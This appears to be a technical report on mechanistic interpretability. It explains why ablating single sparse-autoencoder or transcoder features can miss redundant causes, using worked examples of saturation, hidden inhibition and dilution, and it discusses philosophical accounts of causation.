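# Redundant upstream features and the limits of single-feature ablation in language-model circuits

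## Features, circuits and what an ablation measures

Single-feature ablation is a test used in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. A researcher overwrites one internal variable of a language model with a neutral value, such as zero, and measures how the model's behaviour changes. A large change counts as evidence that the variable contributes to the behaviour. Redundancy makes it unsafe to infer from the absence of any change that the variable doesn't contribute, as researchers often do. If two variables drive the same later step, removing either one may barely change the model's behaviour, even though both contribute to it.

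### The residual stream

A transformer, the standard type of language model, processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). It turns each token into a vector, called an embedding, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which move information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately using simple nonlinear units called neurons. The attention heads and the MLP each add their output to the vector at each position rather than replacing it.

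Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. At layer $L$ it is the embedding plus everything that the earlier layers have added:

$$x^{(L)} = e + \sum_{l<L} \left( \text{attention}^{(l)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)} \right)$$

A later component takes weighted sums of the entries in this total as its input, and each weighted sum can be split into one share per earlier component. (Models also rescale the stream before each layer. Elhage and colleagues set this aside because, apart from a varying scale factor, it can be folded into the neighbouring weights.) The total does not show which components contributed to it, so a later component receives the same input whether one earlier component contributes 5 or two contribute 2.5 each.

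### Features and the error term

A single neuron often fires on many unrelated subjects, which makes neurons difficult units to study. The usual explanation is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons, with each concept as a direction in activation space and the directions overlapping slightly. This report calls such a direction a feature. In practice, features are the directions that an auxiliary network has picked out, and each tends to represent one recognisable thing.

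One such network is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three of them on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. The SAE's encoder takes an activation vector $x$ and computes one number per feature,

$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

where ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The decoder multiplies each $f_i$ by that feature's direction and adds up the results, which should come out close to $x$. Training penalises the distance between the rebuilt vector and the original, and also the total size of the feature activations, so most features sit at zero on any given token. The largest of the three SAEs had about 34 million features. In all three, the average token activated fewer than 300. One feature in the largest SAE fires most strongly on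 mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge.

The rebuilt vector never quite matches. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the full decomposition as

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\, v_i + b + \varepsilon(x)$$

with $v_i$ for the feature directions, $b$ for a constant, and $\varepsilon$ for the error term, which is whatever the SAE failed to rebuild. In their SAEs for Pythia-70M, a small open model, the error held 1 to 15 percent of the variance. The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65 percent, so up to 35 percent went unexplained. This remainder is not just noise. When Marks and colleagues removed the error terms from the residual stream, performance on their grammar tasks suffered badly. So a researcher who ablates a feature leaves in place an unlabelled remainder that may carry some of the same information.

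A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it approximates a step of the model's computation instead of describing the model's state. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) trained transcoders to predict an MLP's output from its input. Each transcoder feature has an encoder vector, which determines how strongly the feature activates on a given input, and a decoder vector, which the transcoder scales by that activation and adds to its output. Recent transcoders can be wide, with 163,840 features each in those for the Qwen-3 models in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) and in those used in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026).

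In a cross-layer version, features take their input at one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer model with their largest cross-layer version. The most likely next token stayed the same on half of a set of test prompts that excluded the easiest predictions. This is impressive for a substitute built from sparse parts, but its top prediction still differed from the original model's on the other half.

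Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models and found that many features are copies of single neurons, with the encoder and decoder both closely aligned to the same neuron. In late layers, these copies make up roughly half of the features active at any time. The other features varied more between training runs and matched the MLP's local behaviour less well. Two transcoders trained on the same layer can therefore learn different features, and presumably different numbers of features that perform the same function.

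### From upstream features to circuits

Because the stream is a sum, the direct link between two transcoder features at the same token is easy to write down. Let feature A sit in an earlier layer and feature D in a later one. If A has activation $z_A$ and decoder vector $d_A$, it adds $z_A d_A$ to the stream, and D's encoder vector $e_D$ turns this into a contribution of

$$z_A \, (d_A \cdot e_D)$$

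Dunefsky and colleagues point out that only $z_A$ depends on the input; the dot product comes from the trained weights and stays the same for every prompt. A is then an upstream feature of D, and D a downstream feature of A. (Influence can also pass between tokens through attention heads, which adds terms of a similar kind.)

D's pre-activation is the total input it receives from upstream features, embeddings, error terms and constants. Ameisen and colleagues hold the attention patterns and rescaling factors fixed at their values for the given prompt, so they can treat this total as an exact sum of separate contributions. Their attribution graphs show these sums. A nonlinear function then converts the pre-activation into D's activation. ReLU sets negative values to zero, while JumpReLU, which Ameisen and colleagues use, outputs zero until the pre-activation exceeds a threshold. With either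 function, the activation cannot fall below zero, however negative the pre-activation is.

A circuit is the subset of a model's components and connections that researchers credit with a given behaviour. When the components are features, the circuit is a directed graph with arrows running from upstream to downstream features and then to the output. Marks and colleagues built such graphs for subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M. For each feature and error term, they estimated how much the output would change if that node alone changed, and they kept the nodes whose estimated effect exceeded a threshold. They used gradients for the estimates because rerunning the model once per node would take too long. To check a circuit, they set everything outside it to average values and measured how much of the model's performance remained. Feature circuits with fewer than 100 nodes recovered most of the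 performance, whereas circuits of raw neurons needed about 1,500 nodes to recover half.

The threshold matters for what follows. A feature whose solo effect is small drops out of the graph, whatever the reason for the smallness.

### One ablation, step by step

Suppose a transcoder feature activates on plural nouns, and we ablate it on the prompt "The teachers". For prompts like this one, Marks and colleagues use the log probability of "are" minus the log probability of "is" as their metric.

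1. Run the model normally. Record the feature's activation (say 5), the activations of the later features, and the metric.
2. Pick a reference value, say 0. Multiply the difference, −5, by the feature's decoder vector and add the result to the MLP's output at that token. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* describes the edit in this form. Since only the difference goes in, the layer's other features and its error term keep their recorded values.
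3. Rerun the later layers. Every attention head, MLP and feature above the edit computes its value afresh from the altered stream.
4. Compare the new values with the recorded ones.

Rerunning the later layers lets the edit spread through every route. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, contrast this with path patching, in which the edit reaches only one chosen component.

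What an ablation measures depends on the reference value that replaces the feature's activation. Zero ablation measures what happens without the feature at all. Heimersheim and Nanda see no special meaning in an activation of zero for most model components, and *reward-lens* (2026), a paper on a software library for inspecting models that score text, warns that zeroing a component by construction pushes a network outside its ordinary range of states. Zero is easier to justify for SAE features because it is their default value, the one they take on most inputs (Mueller 2024, *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*). Mean ablation uses the feature's average over a dataset, which removes what is specific to the prompt and keeps what is typical of the data. If every prompt in the dataset has a plural subject, a plural feature's average will be about as large as its activation on any one of those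 prompts, so the ablation will remove very little.

A patched value comes from another prompt, here perhaps "The teacher", so patching isolates the difference between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of patching activations from "The Louvre is in" into "The Colosseum is in". This identifies the parts of the model that handle the landmark but not those that register English text, because both prompts are in English. A feature with the same activation on both prompts will show no effect, because patching leaves its value unchanged.

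Patching can also run in either direction between a clean prompt, which produces the behaviour, and a corrupted prompt, which is an altered version of it. Noising puts corrupted activations into the clean run to find which ones break the behaviour. Denoising puts clean activations into the corrupted run to find which ones restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda read a positive noising result as a sign that the activations were necessary to maintain the behaviour, and a positive denoising result as a sign that they were sufficient to restore it. They stress that the same component can matter in one direction and appear irrelevant in the other, depending on how its contribution combines with those of other components. Zero and mean ablation resemble noising because both start from a normal run and damage it.

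### Three places to look for an effect

"The ablation had an effect" can refer to the downstream feature's pre-activation, to its activation, or to the model's output. These need not agree.

Suppose that removing A takes 4 away from D's pre-activation, and that D uses ReLU. If D's pre-activation stood at 6, it falls to 2, and so does the activation. If it stood at 3, it falls to −1, but the activation stops at 0 and registers a loss of only 3. If it stood at −2, it falls to −6, and the activation shows nothing, because it was zero before and is zero after. (In a real run the loss may also differ from A's direct contribution, since the layers between A and D respond to the edit as well.)

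The output is further downstream than D, which is one of many features that feed it, and the choice of metric can exaggerate an effect or hide it. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference, the gap between the model's raw scores for two candidate answers, because each component's addition to the residual stream shifts it by a roughly fixed amount. By contrast, adding 2 to one logit can raise that answer's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Accuracy is cruder still because it changes only when the top answer does, so ablating a component that contributes substantially can show no effect.

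Mueller shows how much it can matter where an effect is measured. Marks and colleagues had found a circuit that Pythia-70M uses to continue numbered lists. It contained a layer-3 feature for succession, the step from one item to the next, but no arrows led into that feature, so the graph did not show how the model computes it. Mueller applied the same method again and changed only the target, from the output to the activation of the succession feature. This revealed a chain in which features for particular numbers in the lowest layer fed features for sequences of numbers, which fed features for increasing sequences. The original graph had left these out because its nodes were selected by their effect on the output. This is a single case, with feature labels that Mueller assigned by hand, but it is enough to show that finding no measurable effect on the output does not establish that a feature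 has no effect on the next feature.

If ablating a feature changes nothing, that does not by itself show that the feature does nothing. Researchers can make this inference without noticing when they rule out a feature, and circuit-finding methods make it every time a node falls below the threshold. Some of the ways it fails are easy to guard against. The feature may have been at zero on that prompt, the reference value may have been close to the original one, or the metric may have been too coarse. The harder case is a feature that was active and was removed by the ablation, yet a sensitive metric did not change. Concluding that such a feature does nothing assumes that nothing else in the model was supplying the same push. A single-feature ablation cannot test that assumption because it leaves all the sibling features in place. These are the other upstream features that push the same downstream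 feature in the same direction on the same input.

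## How a second feature hides the first

The simplest case has two upstream features and one downstream feature, whose activation is

$$B = \text{sigmoid}(4a_1 + 4a_2 - 2)$$

Here $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the activations of the upstream features, and the sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-u})$, is an S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Mueller imagines one unit that detects geographical terms, another that detects political terms, and a third, downstream of both, that predicts country names. Both detectors would fire on a sentence about a border treaty, so let $a_1 = a_2 = 1$. The weights, like the other formulas worked through below, are made up for illustration and not measured from a model.

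With both features active, the pre-activation is 6 and $B$ is 0.998. With only one, the pre-activation is 2 and $B$ is 0.881. With neither, the pre-activation is −2 and $B$ is 0.119. Removing either feature alone lowers $B$ by 0.117, while removing both lowers it by 0.878, nearly four times the sum of the two single effects (0.233).

If a researcher removes the features one after the other, $B$ falls by 0.117 after the first removal and by a further 0.762 after the second. The weights are equal, so the order of removal doesn't change these numbers. Both features push $B$ by the same amount at the same time, so neither is a backup that becomes active only when the other is removed. This is roughly what philosophers call overdetermination.

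### What a cutoff does to the pair

Suppose a researcher keeps only features whose removal lowers $B$ by at least 0.2. If she removes each of the two features separately from the intact model, neither removal lowers $B$ that much, so she discards both. Her circuit then doesn't explain the rise in $B$ from 0.119 to 0.998 that the two features cause together.

Effects in a neural network come in degrees, so a partial cause should still have a measurable effect, and here it has one of 0.117. Mueller argues that overdetermination, a puzzle about all-or-nothing events, arises anyway because researchers usually apply a cutoff that converts these degrees into a yes or a no.

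Methods that delete connections as they go fail differently. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC, an algorithm that works backwards from the output. It removes one connection at a time, measures how much the model's predictions change, and makes the deletion permanent if the change is below a threshold. The same procedure applied to $B$ with a cutoff of 0.2 would delete whichever feature it tried first, because that would lower $B$ by only 0.117. It would then keep the other, because removing that too would lower $B$ by a further 0.762. The remaining circuit gives $B$ = 0.881, so it would pass most checks on whether it reproduces the behaviour, even though half the mechanism is missing.

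Conmy and colleagues found the same failure in a one-layer toy transformer that they built with two attention heads, either of which could produce the output alone. ACDC recovered only one of the heads, and a method that ranks components by gradients recovered neither.

### Which functions hide an effect

The two upstream features each add 4 to the pre-activation. Removing one lowers the pre-activation from 6 to 2, and the output changes little because the sigmoid is flatter in that range. Removing the other as well lowers it by the same amount, from 2 to −2, but the output changes much more because the sigmoid is steep there.

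This can be made exact. If two features contribute $c_1$ and $c_2$ to a pre-activation that then passes through a smooth function $f$, then

$$\text{joint effect} - \text{sum of single effects} = -\,c_1 c_2 \, \overline{f''}$$

where $\overline{f''}$ is the second derivative of $f$, averaged over all the intermediate stages of removing the two features. The second derivative measures curvature, and it is negative where a rising function levels off. The difference on the left is called the interaction, and in the example it is 0.878 − 0.233 = 0.645. Two exciting features hide each other where $f$ levels off, and they do so more the larger their contributions are.

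Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove a result of the same form for whole transformers, with one component in place of the first feature and everything that bypasses it in place of the second. They show that the interaction disappears when the later computation is linear apart from a constant, or when it handles the two inputs separately. The second condition is common in small transformers that researchers compile from hand-written programs to benchmark circuit-finding methods. Of 129 such models, 99 had no interaction above 0.00001 for any component and input pair. A method can therefore do well on many of these benchmarks without being tested on this problem.

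ReLU features don't behave like the sigmoid. Give one the same input:

$$D = \text{ReLU}(4a_1 + 4a_2 - 2)$$

$D$ is 6 with both upstream features and 2 with one, so ablating either feature lowers $D$ by 4, the amount that feature contributed. Because ReLU is linear above zero, ablating an exciting feature removes its full contribution unless that contribution is larger than $D$'s activation, in which case $D$ falls to zero. JumpReLU's threshold can only make the drop larger. If a feature directly excites an active ReLU feature and ablating it still appears to do nothing, the effect must have been flattened somewhere else, probably between $D$ and the point where the researcher measured it.

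In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) set SAE features of GPT-2 small to zero one at a time and recorded the average change in the activations of features one layer up. They warn that a feature with a redundant "sibling" would appear to have no effect, because the sibling would still make the downstream feature fire. This is true of whether the downstream feature fires at all, but they measured how strongly it fired. Where two siblings' contributions simply add up, removing one would weaken the activation, so the warning applies in full only where the route from one layer to the next saturates.

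### Hidden inhibition

A ReLU feature that sits at zero is a different matter, because it can hide the features that keep it there. Take

$$C = \text{ReLU}(1 - 3a_1 - 3a_2)$$

With both inhibitors on, the pre-activation of $C$ is −5, so $C$ is 0. Removing one inhibitor raises the pre-activation to −2, and $C$ is still 0. Removing both inhibitors raises the pre-activation to 1, so $C$ is active at 1.

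Ablating each feature alone has exactly zero effect on the activation. In the sigmoid example, a lower cutoff or a more precise measurement would have revealed the missing 0.117, but neither would help here. Hidden inhibition is also easy to overlook because researchers explaining a behaviour normally start from the features that are active.

The pattern is older than research on language models. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, drew a small network with two inputs, both set to 1, in which changing either input to 0 leaves the output as it was. The cause is a hidden ReLU unit that both inputs push down to zero. Shrikumar and colleagues used it to argue that tests which perturb one input at a time can underestimate features whose contribution has saturated. (Gradients fail there too.)

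In logical terms $C$ is a NOR gate, which is on only when both inputs are off. *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks* (2026) builds such gates from ReLU neurons. NOR and AND (on only when both inputs are on) each need one neuron. OR (on when either input is on) needs two in sequence, the second inverting a NOR. The toy model of Conmy and colleagues also uses this construction, $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x - y)$. So features that excite the output can hide each other in a ReLU network, but only through an intermediate unit that suppresses the output unless at least one of them silences it.

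### Attention, normalisation and probabilities

Transformers contain several other functions that level off. An attention head scores the tokens it could draw information from, and the softmax function turns these scores into weights that add up to 1. With only two tokens, the weight on the first is the sigmoid of the difference between the two scores. Suppose the first token's score would be 2 below the second's, but two features at the first token each add 4 to it. The formula for $B$ then gives the head's weight on the first token, which is again 0.998 with both features, 0.881 with one and 0.119 with neither.

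The next-token probabilities also come from a softmax. With two candidate words and a logit difference of 6 with both features, 2 with one removed and −2 with both removed, the numbers are the same as before. Measuring the logit difference instead of the probability avoids the problem, because each feature then contributes 4 and the pair contributes 8. The attention weight has no equivalent remedy. The head passes on information in proportion to that weight, so the flattening happens inside the model and every later component receives the flattened result.

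Layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before each layer, also flattens effects, though less obviously. It divides the vector by a measure of its overall size. Suppose two features each write 4 units along the same direction, and everything else in the stream amounts to 3 units at right angles to it. After division by the vector's length, the component along the shared direction is $8/\sqrt{8^2+3^2} = 0.936$ with both features, $4/\sqrt{4^2+3^2} = 0.8$ with one, and 0 with neither. Removing either feature alone lowers the component by 0.136, while removing both lowers it by 0.936, which is 3.4 times the sum of the two individual reductions. Removing one feature shortens the vector, so the division shrinks the other feature's contribution less, which partly makes up for the loss.

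### Dilution

A feature may also have a small effect when ablated alone because its contribution really is small. Suppose a thousand upstream features each contribute 0.1 percent of a downstream feature's activation, and the contributions are additive. Removing any one lowers the activation by 0.1 percent. A cutoff of 0.2 discards all thousand, and with them everything that drives the downstream feature, which damages the circuit as badly as in the sigmoid example.

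The reason is different, though. Each feature's tiny effect is its whole contribution, and no other feature hides any of it. Removing a hundred of these features causes a 10 percent loss and removing all of them causes a 100 percent loss, as the single effects predict. Mueller expects that when several components drive the same effect, their contributions will often add up in this way, so that each has a measurable share researchers can discover. That is reassuring for two or three components, but with a thousand, each share may be real and still fall below the noise or the cutoff.

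Averaging over more prompts or lowering the cutoff will eventually reveal a diluted feature, but neither will reveal the inhibitors of $C$.

### Comparing the joint effect with the sum

To tell these cases apart, a researcher removes each feature on its own, adds up the effects, and compares that sum with the effect of removing all the features together. The table gives the results for the constructed cases, with an AND gate for contrast.

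| Constructed case | Each single effect | Sum | Joint effect | Joint ÷ sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturation: $\text{sigmoid}(4a_1+4a_2-2)$ | 0.117 | 0.233 | 0.878 | 3.8 |
| Hidden inhibition: $\text{ReLU}(1-3a_1-3a_2)$ | 0 | 0 | 1 (a rise) | undefined |
| Dilution: 1,000 features at 0.001 each | 0.001 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two exciters of a ReLU: $\text{ReLU}(4a_1+4a_2-2)$ | 4 | 8 | 6 | 0.75 |
| AND gate: $\text{ReLU}(a_1+a_2-1)$ | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |

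If ablating the features together has an effect well above the sum of their separate effects, the features were masking one another. If the joint effect equals the sum, the single ablations were accurate, even if their effects were small. If the joint effect is below the sum, the separate effects overlap. In the AND gate, for example, removing either input does all the damage, so adding the two effects counts the same damage twice.

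Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, looked for these patterns in GPT-2 small. They sorted the connections of a circuit into AND gates, OR gates and ADDER gates, in which each input adds its own share, and then removed one or two connections at random from each gate. Removing one connection from an OR gate barely changed the model's predictions. In AND gates, removing one or two had about the same effect, and in ADDER gates removing two had a much larger effect than removing one. Removing two should also have a larger effect than removing one in an OR gate, so telling it apart from an ADDER gate still requires comparing the joint effect with the sum of the separate effects. In an OR gate, removing two has more than twice the effect of removing one.

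The task in that experiment is indirect object identification (IOI), a standard one in which the model reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) applies the full comparison to eleven attention heads that earlier research had linked to copying the right name, some of them as backups. The model's margin in favour of the right answer was 2.57. The effects of removing each head alone added up to 0.67, but removing all eleven together reduced the margin by 1.30. For a random set of eleven heads, the effects were roughly additive. This control matters because removing that many heads might have had more than the summed effect whatever the heads were doing. The excess doesn't show why the heads hide one another, since it can arise both from heads that all act at once and from heads that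 step in only after an ablation.

The comparison can also reveal the effects of units that look irrelevant when ablated alone. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) studies a language model with logic-like units in its MLPs. Ablating a unit that separates function words from content words changed next-token predictions by less than 0.001 nats, a negligible amount that is consistent with dilution. But removing a whole block of units had a larger effect than the sum of the single removals, so the single removals hid at least part of the block's effect. The paper describes the result as redundancy rather than irrelevance.

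The effect of removing components together can also be smaller than the sum of their individual effects. *Accordion* (2026) describes a model that runs some of its layers a second time. For layers 7 to 9, the loss increases from removing each repetition alone added up to 24.65 thousandths of a nat per token, while removing all three together raised the loss by only 8.07. Across four groups of three adjacent layers, the joint increase was 15 to 33 percent of the sum. For layers spaced further apart, it was 96 to 103 percent. A plausible explanation is that adjacent repetitions build on one another, so removing one also removes much of the benefit of the others.

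The word "redundancy" can refer to opposite results. When one feature hides another, ablating both has a larger effect than the sum of the effects of ablating each alone. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026), a study of a model trained on biological cell data, uses the word for joint effects smaller than that sum, where the damage overlaps. A reader has to check whether the joint effect was larger or smaller than the sum before concluding anything from the label.

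### When the comparison misleads

The test works only if the joint ablation includes every sibling. Adding a third feature with the same weight to the sigmoid example raises the pre-activation to 10. Removing one feature then lowers the output by 0.002, and removing two lowers it by 0.119. Both drops are below the cutoff of 0.2, so the test detects the features only when all three are removed, which lowers the output by 0.881. Siblings can also be hard to collect because they may be at different tokens. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the features behind a chatbot's persona, found in a preliminary check that ablating a single feature rarely changed the behaviour known to be tied to it. According to the paper, this is partly because several features can share one representation, and partly because the model uses the same information at more than one token, each with its own features.

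A large set of features may also contain none that duplicate each other. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports that GPT-2 still answered correctly on 98 percent of IOI prompts after fifteen features for particular names were removed. The paper concludes that the network has redundant pathways, which may be true, but this result doesn't establish it. Each feature responds mainly to its own name, so most of the fifteen were probably close to zero on any given prompt, and removing them would have changed little. Accuracy would also stay high if each feature added only a small amount to a large margin between the correct name and the alternative.

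The size of the edit also matters. If a researcher lowers each feature in the sigmoid example by a tenth instead of removing it, the single effects are 0.0012 each and the joint effect is 0.0030, about 1.2 times their sum. The features look nearly additive and nearly irrelevant because the edit stays on the flat top of the curve. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found the corresponding pattern in trained models: interactions were very small when the clean and corrupted prompts were nearly the same, and grew as the patched activations moved further from the originals. An additive result from a small edit is therefore weak evidence that no feature's effect is hidden.

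In the original example, joint ablation reveals an effect of 0.878, of which the single ablations account for 0.233. The remaining 0.645 depends on both features. Comparing the joint and single ablations does not show how to divide it between them, even when the joint ablation is complete and forceful.

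## Whether a redundant feature is a cause

Whether each feature in the sigmoid example causes $B$ to be high depends on what "cause" means, so the ablation results don't settle it. The meaning that most interpretability researchers rely on is known to fail in cases like this.

### The counterfactual test

David Hume described a cause and its effect as two objects where, "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed". According to Hitchcock, in *Asymmetry and Overdetermination in Swain's Counterfactual Theory of Causation*, this idea lay dormant for more than two centuries until David Lewis revived it. In *Causation* (1973), Lewis used it to define causal dependence. If events $c$ and $e$ both occurred, then $e$ depends causally on $c$ when $e$ would not have occurred without $c$.

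Lewis considers what happens in the possible worlds without $c$ that are most similar to the actual one, and he accepts that similarity is vague. A researcher studying a neural network can overwrite the feature's activation and rerun the model. Some vagueness remains, because "without the feature" could mean setting its activation to zero or to its average value.

In Lewis's theory, counterfactual dependence is enough for causation but isn't required, since $c$ also causes $e$ if a chain of dependences leads from $c$ to $e$. So even for the philosopher most closely associated with the counterfactual test, failing it doesn't prove that something isn't a cause.

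Mueller illustrates the problem with an example he credits to Ned Hall, the philosopher who wrote *Two Concepts of Causation*. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a glass bottle at the same time, and the rocks shatter it. Without Suzy's throw the bottle would still have shattered, because of Billy's, and the same holds the other way round. By the counterfactual test, neither throw caused the bottle to break. (In another common version Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's finds the bottle already broken. That is preemption, a different problem.)

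Lewis's chains of counterfactual dependence don't solve the case where both rocks hit the bottle. Suzy's rock hitting the bottle depends on her throw, but the shattering doesn't depend on her rock hitting, because Billy's hits too. In *Causation as Influence* (2004), Lewis calls it obvious that the simplest counterfactual analysis fails when causes are redundant.

### Mueller's argument

Mueller applies this to neural networks. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

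1. Interpretability researchers look for causes by changing a component and checking whether the output changes.
2. If several causes are each enough for an effect, the effect doesn't depend on any one of them.
3. Neural networks are highly redundant, so several components will often have similar effects on the same downstream component.
4. Ablating components one at a time will therefore miss causes systematically.

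The description of research practice is fair, but the problem comes from changing one component at a time rather than from counterfactuals, since a joint ablation is also a counterfactual test. Mueller reaches a similar view. He considers replacing counterfactuals with regularity theories, which define causes by what regularly accompanies what, but he thinks these reduce to treating correlation as causation. He also considers theories in which a cause passes on some conserved quantity, and asks what that quantity could be in a transformer. He keeps counterfactuals because researchers can intervene on any part of a network.

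The claim about dependence is true of all-or-nothing effects, but it holds for graded effects only where something between the features and the measurement levels off, as the sigmoid and ReLU examples showed.

The claim about redundancy matters most and has the weakest support. Mueller cites studies that found redundancy in pretrained networks, including in how they handle grammatical agreement. He also points out that researchers can prune models, or train smaller models to imitate them, without losing much performance. But the pruned parts may have been unused, and the smaller model is a different network. Neither result shows that two features were driving the same downstream feature on the same input, which the argument requires.

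Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, although there were already examples of preemption. He also expects that shared effects will often be additive, which weakens the claim further. His argument therefore shows what happens if features overdetermine an effect, but not how often they do.

Mueller also answers two objections. One is that missing a few causes is acceptable when there are so many components to search. He replies that models may encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others, so the missing features wouldn't be a random sample. If a model stored grammar in many places and rare facts in only one, for example, ablating single features would reveal the features for rare facts but miss many of those for grammar. He doesn't show that any such pattern exists, but because it might, researchers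 can't assume that the features they find are typical of those they miss.

The other objection is that activations vary continuously rather than being on or off. Lewis's later theory seems to help, since it counts $c$ as a cause of $e$ if $c$ influences how $e$ occurs. Mueller agrees that this makes partial causes easier to handle, but he also replies that components that all push a later one towards similar values would still be hard to recover one at a time.

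The reply is strongest for hidden inhibition. Replacing yes-or-no causation with degrees of influence does not help with an inhibitor of $C$, because its influence is exactly zero as long as the other inhibitor is active.

### Causes as parts of sufficient conditions

Another approach starts from the conditions that are sufficient for an effect. Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, considers a house fire that experts blame on a short circuit. The short circuit wasn't necessary, because an overturned oil stove could also have started a fire. It wasn't sufficient either, because the fire also needed flammable material nearby and no working sprinkler in the right place. But it was sufficient together with those conditions, and they would not have been sufficient without it. Mackie calls the short circuit an INUS condition, which he defines as "an insufficient but necessary part of a condition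 which is itself unnecessary but sufficient".

In symbols, $A$ is an INUS condition of $P$ if $P$ occurs exactly when

$$(A \text{ and } X) \text{ or } Y$$

where neither $A$ nor $X$ is sufficient alone. $Y$ covers all the other ways in which $P$ could come about.

A redundant feature can meet this definition. Suppose either of two siblings will activate a downstream feature $D$ if no strong inhibitor is active. Let $A$ be the first sibling, $X$ the absence of strong inhibitors, and $Y$ the second sibling combined with $X$. Then $A$ is an INUS condition of $D$'s activity, and by symmetry so is the second sibling, even when both are active.

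For $A$ to have caused $P$ on a particular occasion, Mackie also requires that every sufficient condition that doesn't include $A$ was absent on that occasion. When both siblings are active, neither meets this requirement, so his account counts neither as a cause. Mackie recognises the problem in two cases: a barn that catches fire when lightning and a burning cigarette reach the straw together, and a man shot through the heart by two bullets at once. He says that we would ordinarily hesitate to call either bullet the cause of death, but that we are free to extend the word to such cases.

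Dropping his extra requirement would count both siblings as causes. Lewis says a typical regularity theory counts as a cause any member of a minimal set of actual conditions that are jointly sufficient for the effect. Suzy and Billy both qualify. But Lewis objects that such theories cannot easily exclude a preempted cause, one that would have produced the effect if something else had not done so. A definition broad enough to include every redundant cause may therefore also include backups that did nothing.

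### Changing the circumstances of the test

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl kept the counterfactual test but changed the circumstances in which it applies. They use structural equations to describe a situation, and each equation gives the value of one variable in terms of others. An intervention replaces a variable's equation with a fixed value, as an ablation fixes the value of a feature.

Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, compares the 2001, 2005 and 2015 versions of the definition. In all three, a set of variables with particular values causes an outcome if three conditions hold. The variables must actually have those values and the outcome must occur. Changing those values must prevent the outcome, possibly while other variables are held fixed. No smaller subset of the variables may pass the same test, so irrelevant facts don't count as part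 of the cause.

The versions differ over the values at which a researcher may hold the other variables. The 2015 version allows only the values they actually had. If $\vec X$ is the proposed cause, $\vec x'$ its alternative values, $\vec W$ the variables held fixed, $\vec w$ their actual values and $\varphi$ the outcome, it requires that

$$[\vec X \leftarrow \vec x',\; \vec W \leftarrow \vec w]\; \neg \varphi$$

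In words, the outcome does not occur when $\vec X$ changes and $\vec W$ keeps its actual values. The 2001 and 2005 versions also allow $\vec W$ to take values it didn't actually have. They add a condition so that this doesn't count non-causes as causes, such as a rock that arrives after the bottle has broken.

Halpern's example is a forest fire that either lightning or a dropped match would have started. Under the two earlier versions, each is a cause, because the fire depends on it when the other is absent. The 2015 version doesn't allow removing one to test the other, so neither is a cause by itself. The cause is the pair, and each is part of it.

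These verdicts correspond to different ablations. Suppose the outcome is that $B$ exceeds 0.5 in the sigmoid example. Under the earlier versions, a researcher may remove $a_2$ before testing $a_1$. Removing $a_1$ then lowers $B$ from 0.881 to 0.119, so $a_1$ counts as a cause. Under the 2015 version, she must leave $a_2$ active when she tests $a_1$ alone, and $B$ remains above 0.5. $B$ falls below 0.5 only when she removes both, so the pair is the cause. The 2015 version has a practical advantage for reading circuits because it distinguishes an OR gate from an AND gate, where each input is a cause by itself. Under the earlier versions, every input is a cause in both gates.

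For equal siblings, the three versions of the definition differ mostly in whether they call each feature a cause or part of a cause. Halpern proves that any part of a cause under the 2015 version is a cause under the other two, and he remarks that what people ordinarily call causes are often parts of causes under the 2015 version.

The definitions disagree more seriously when the contributions are unequal. Halpern imagines two companies that dump 100 and 60 kilograms of pollutant into a river where 80 kilograms is enough to kill the fish. The same structure arises when two upstream features add 100 and 60 to the pre-activation of a downstream feature that activates at 80. Removing the larger feature deactivates the downstream feature, but removing the smaller one does not. Under the 2015 version, the larger feature is a cause and the smaller one isn't even part of a cause. Under the earlier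 versions, the smaller feature is also a cause if the larger one could have had an intermediate value such as 40, because removing the smaller one would then have deactivated the downstream feature. SAE and transcoder features can take intermediate values, so whether the smaller feature is a cause depends on the definition.

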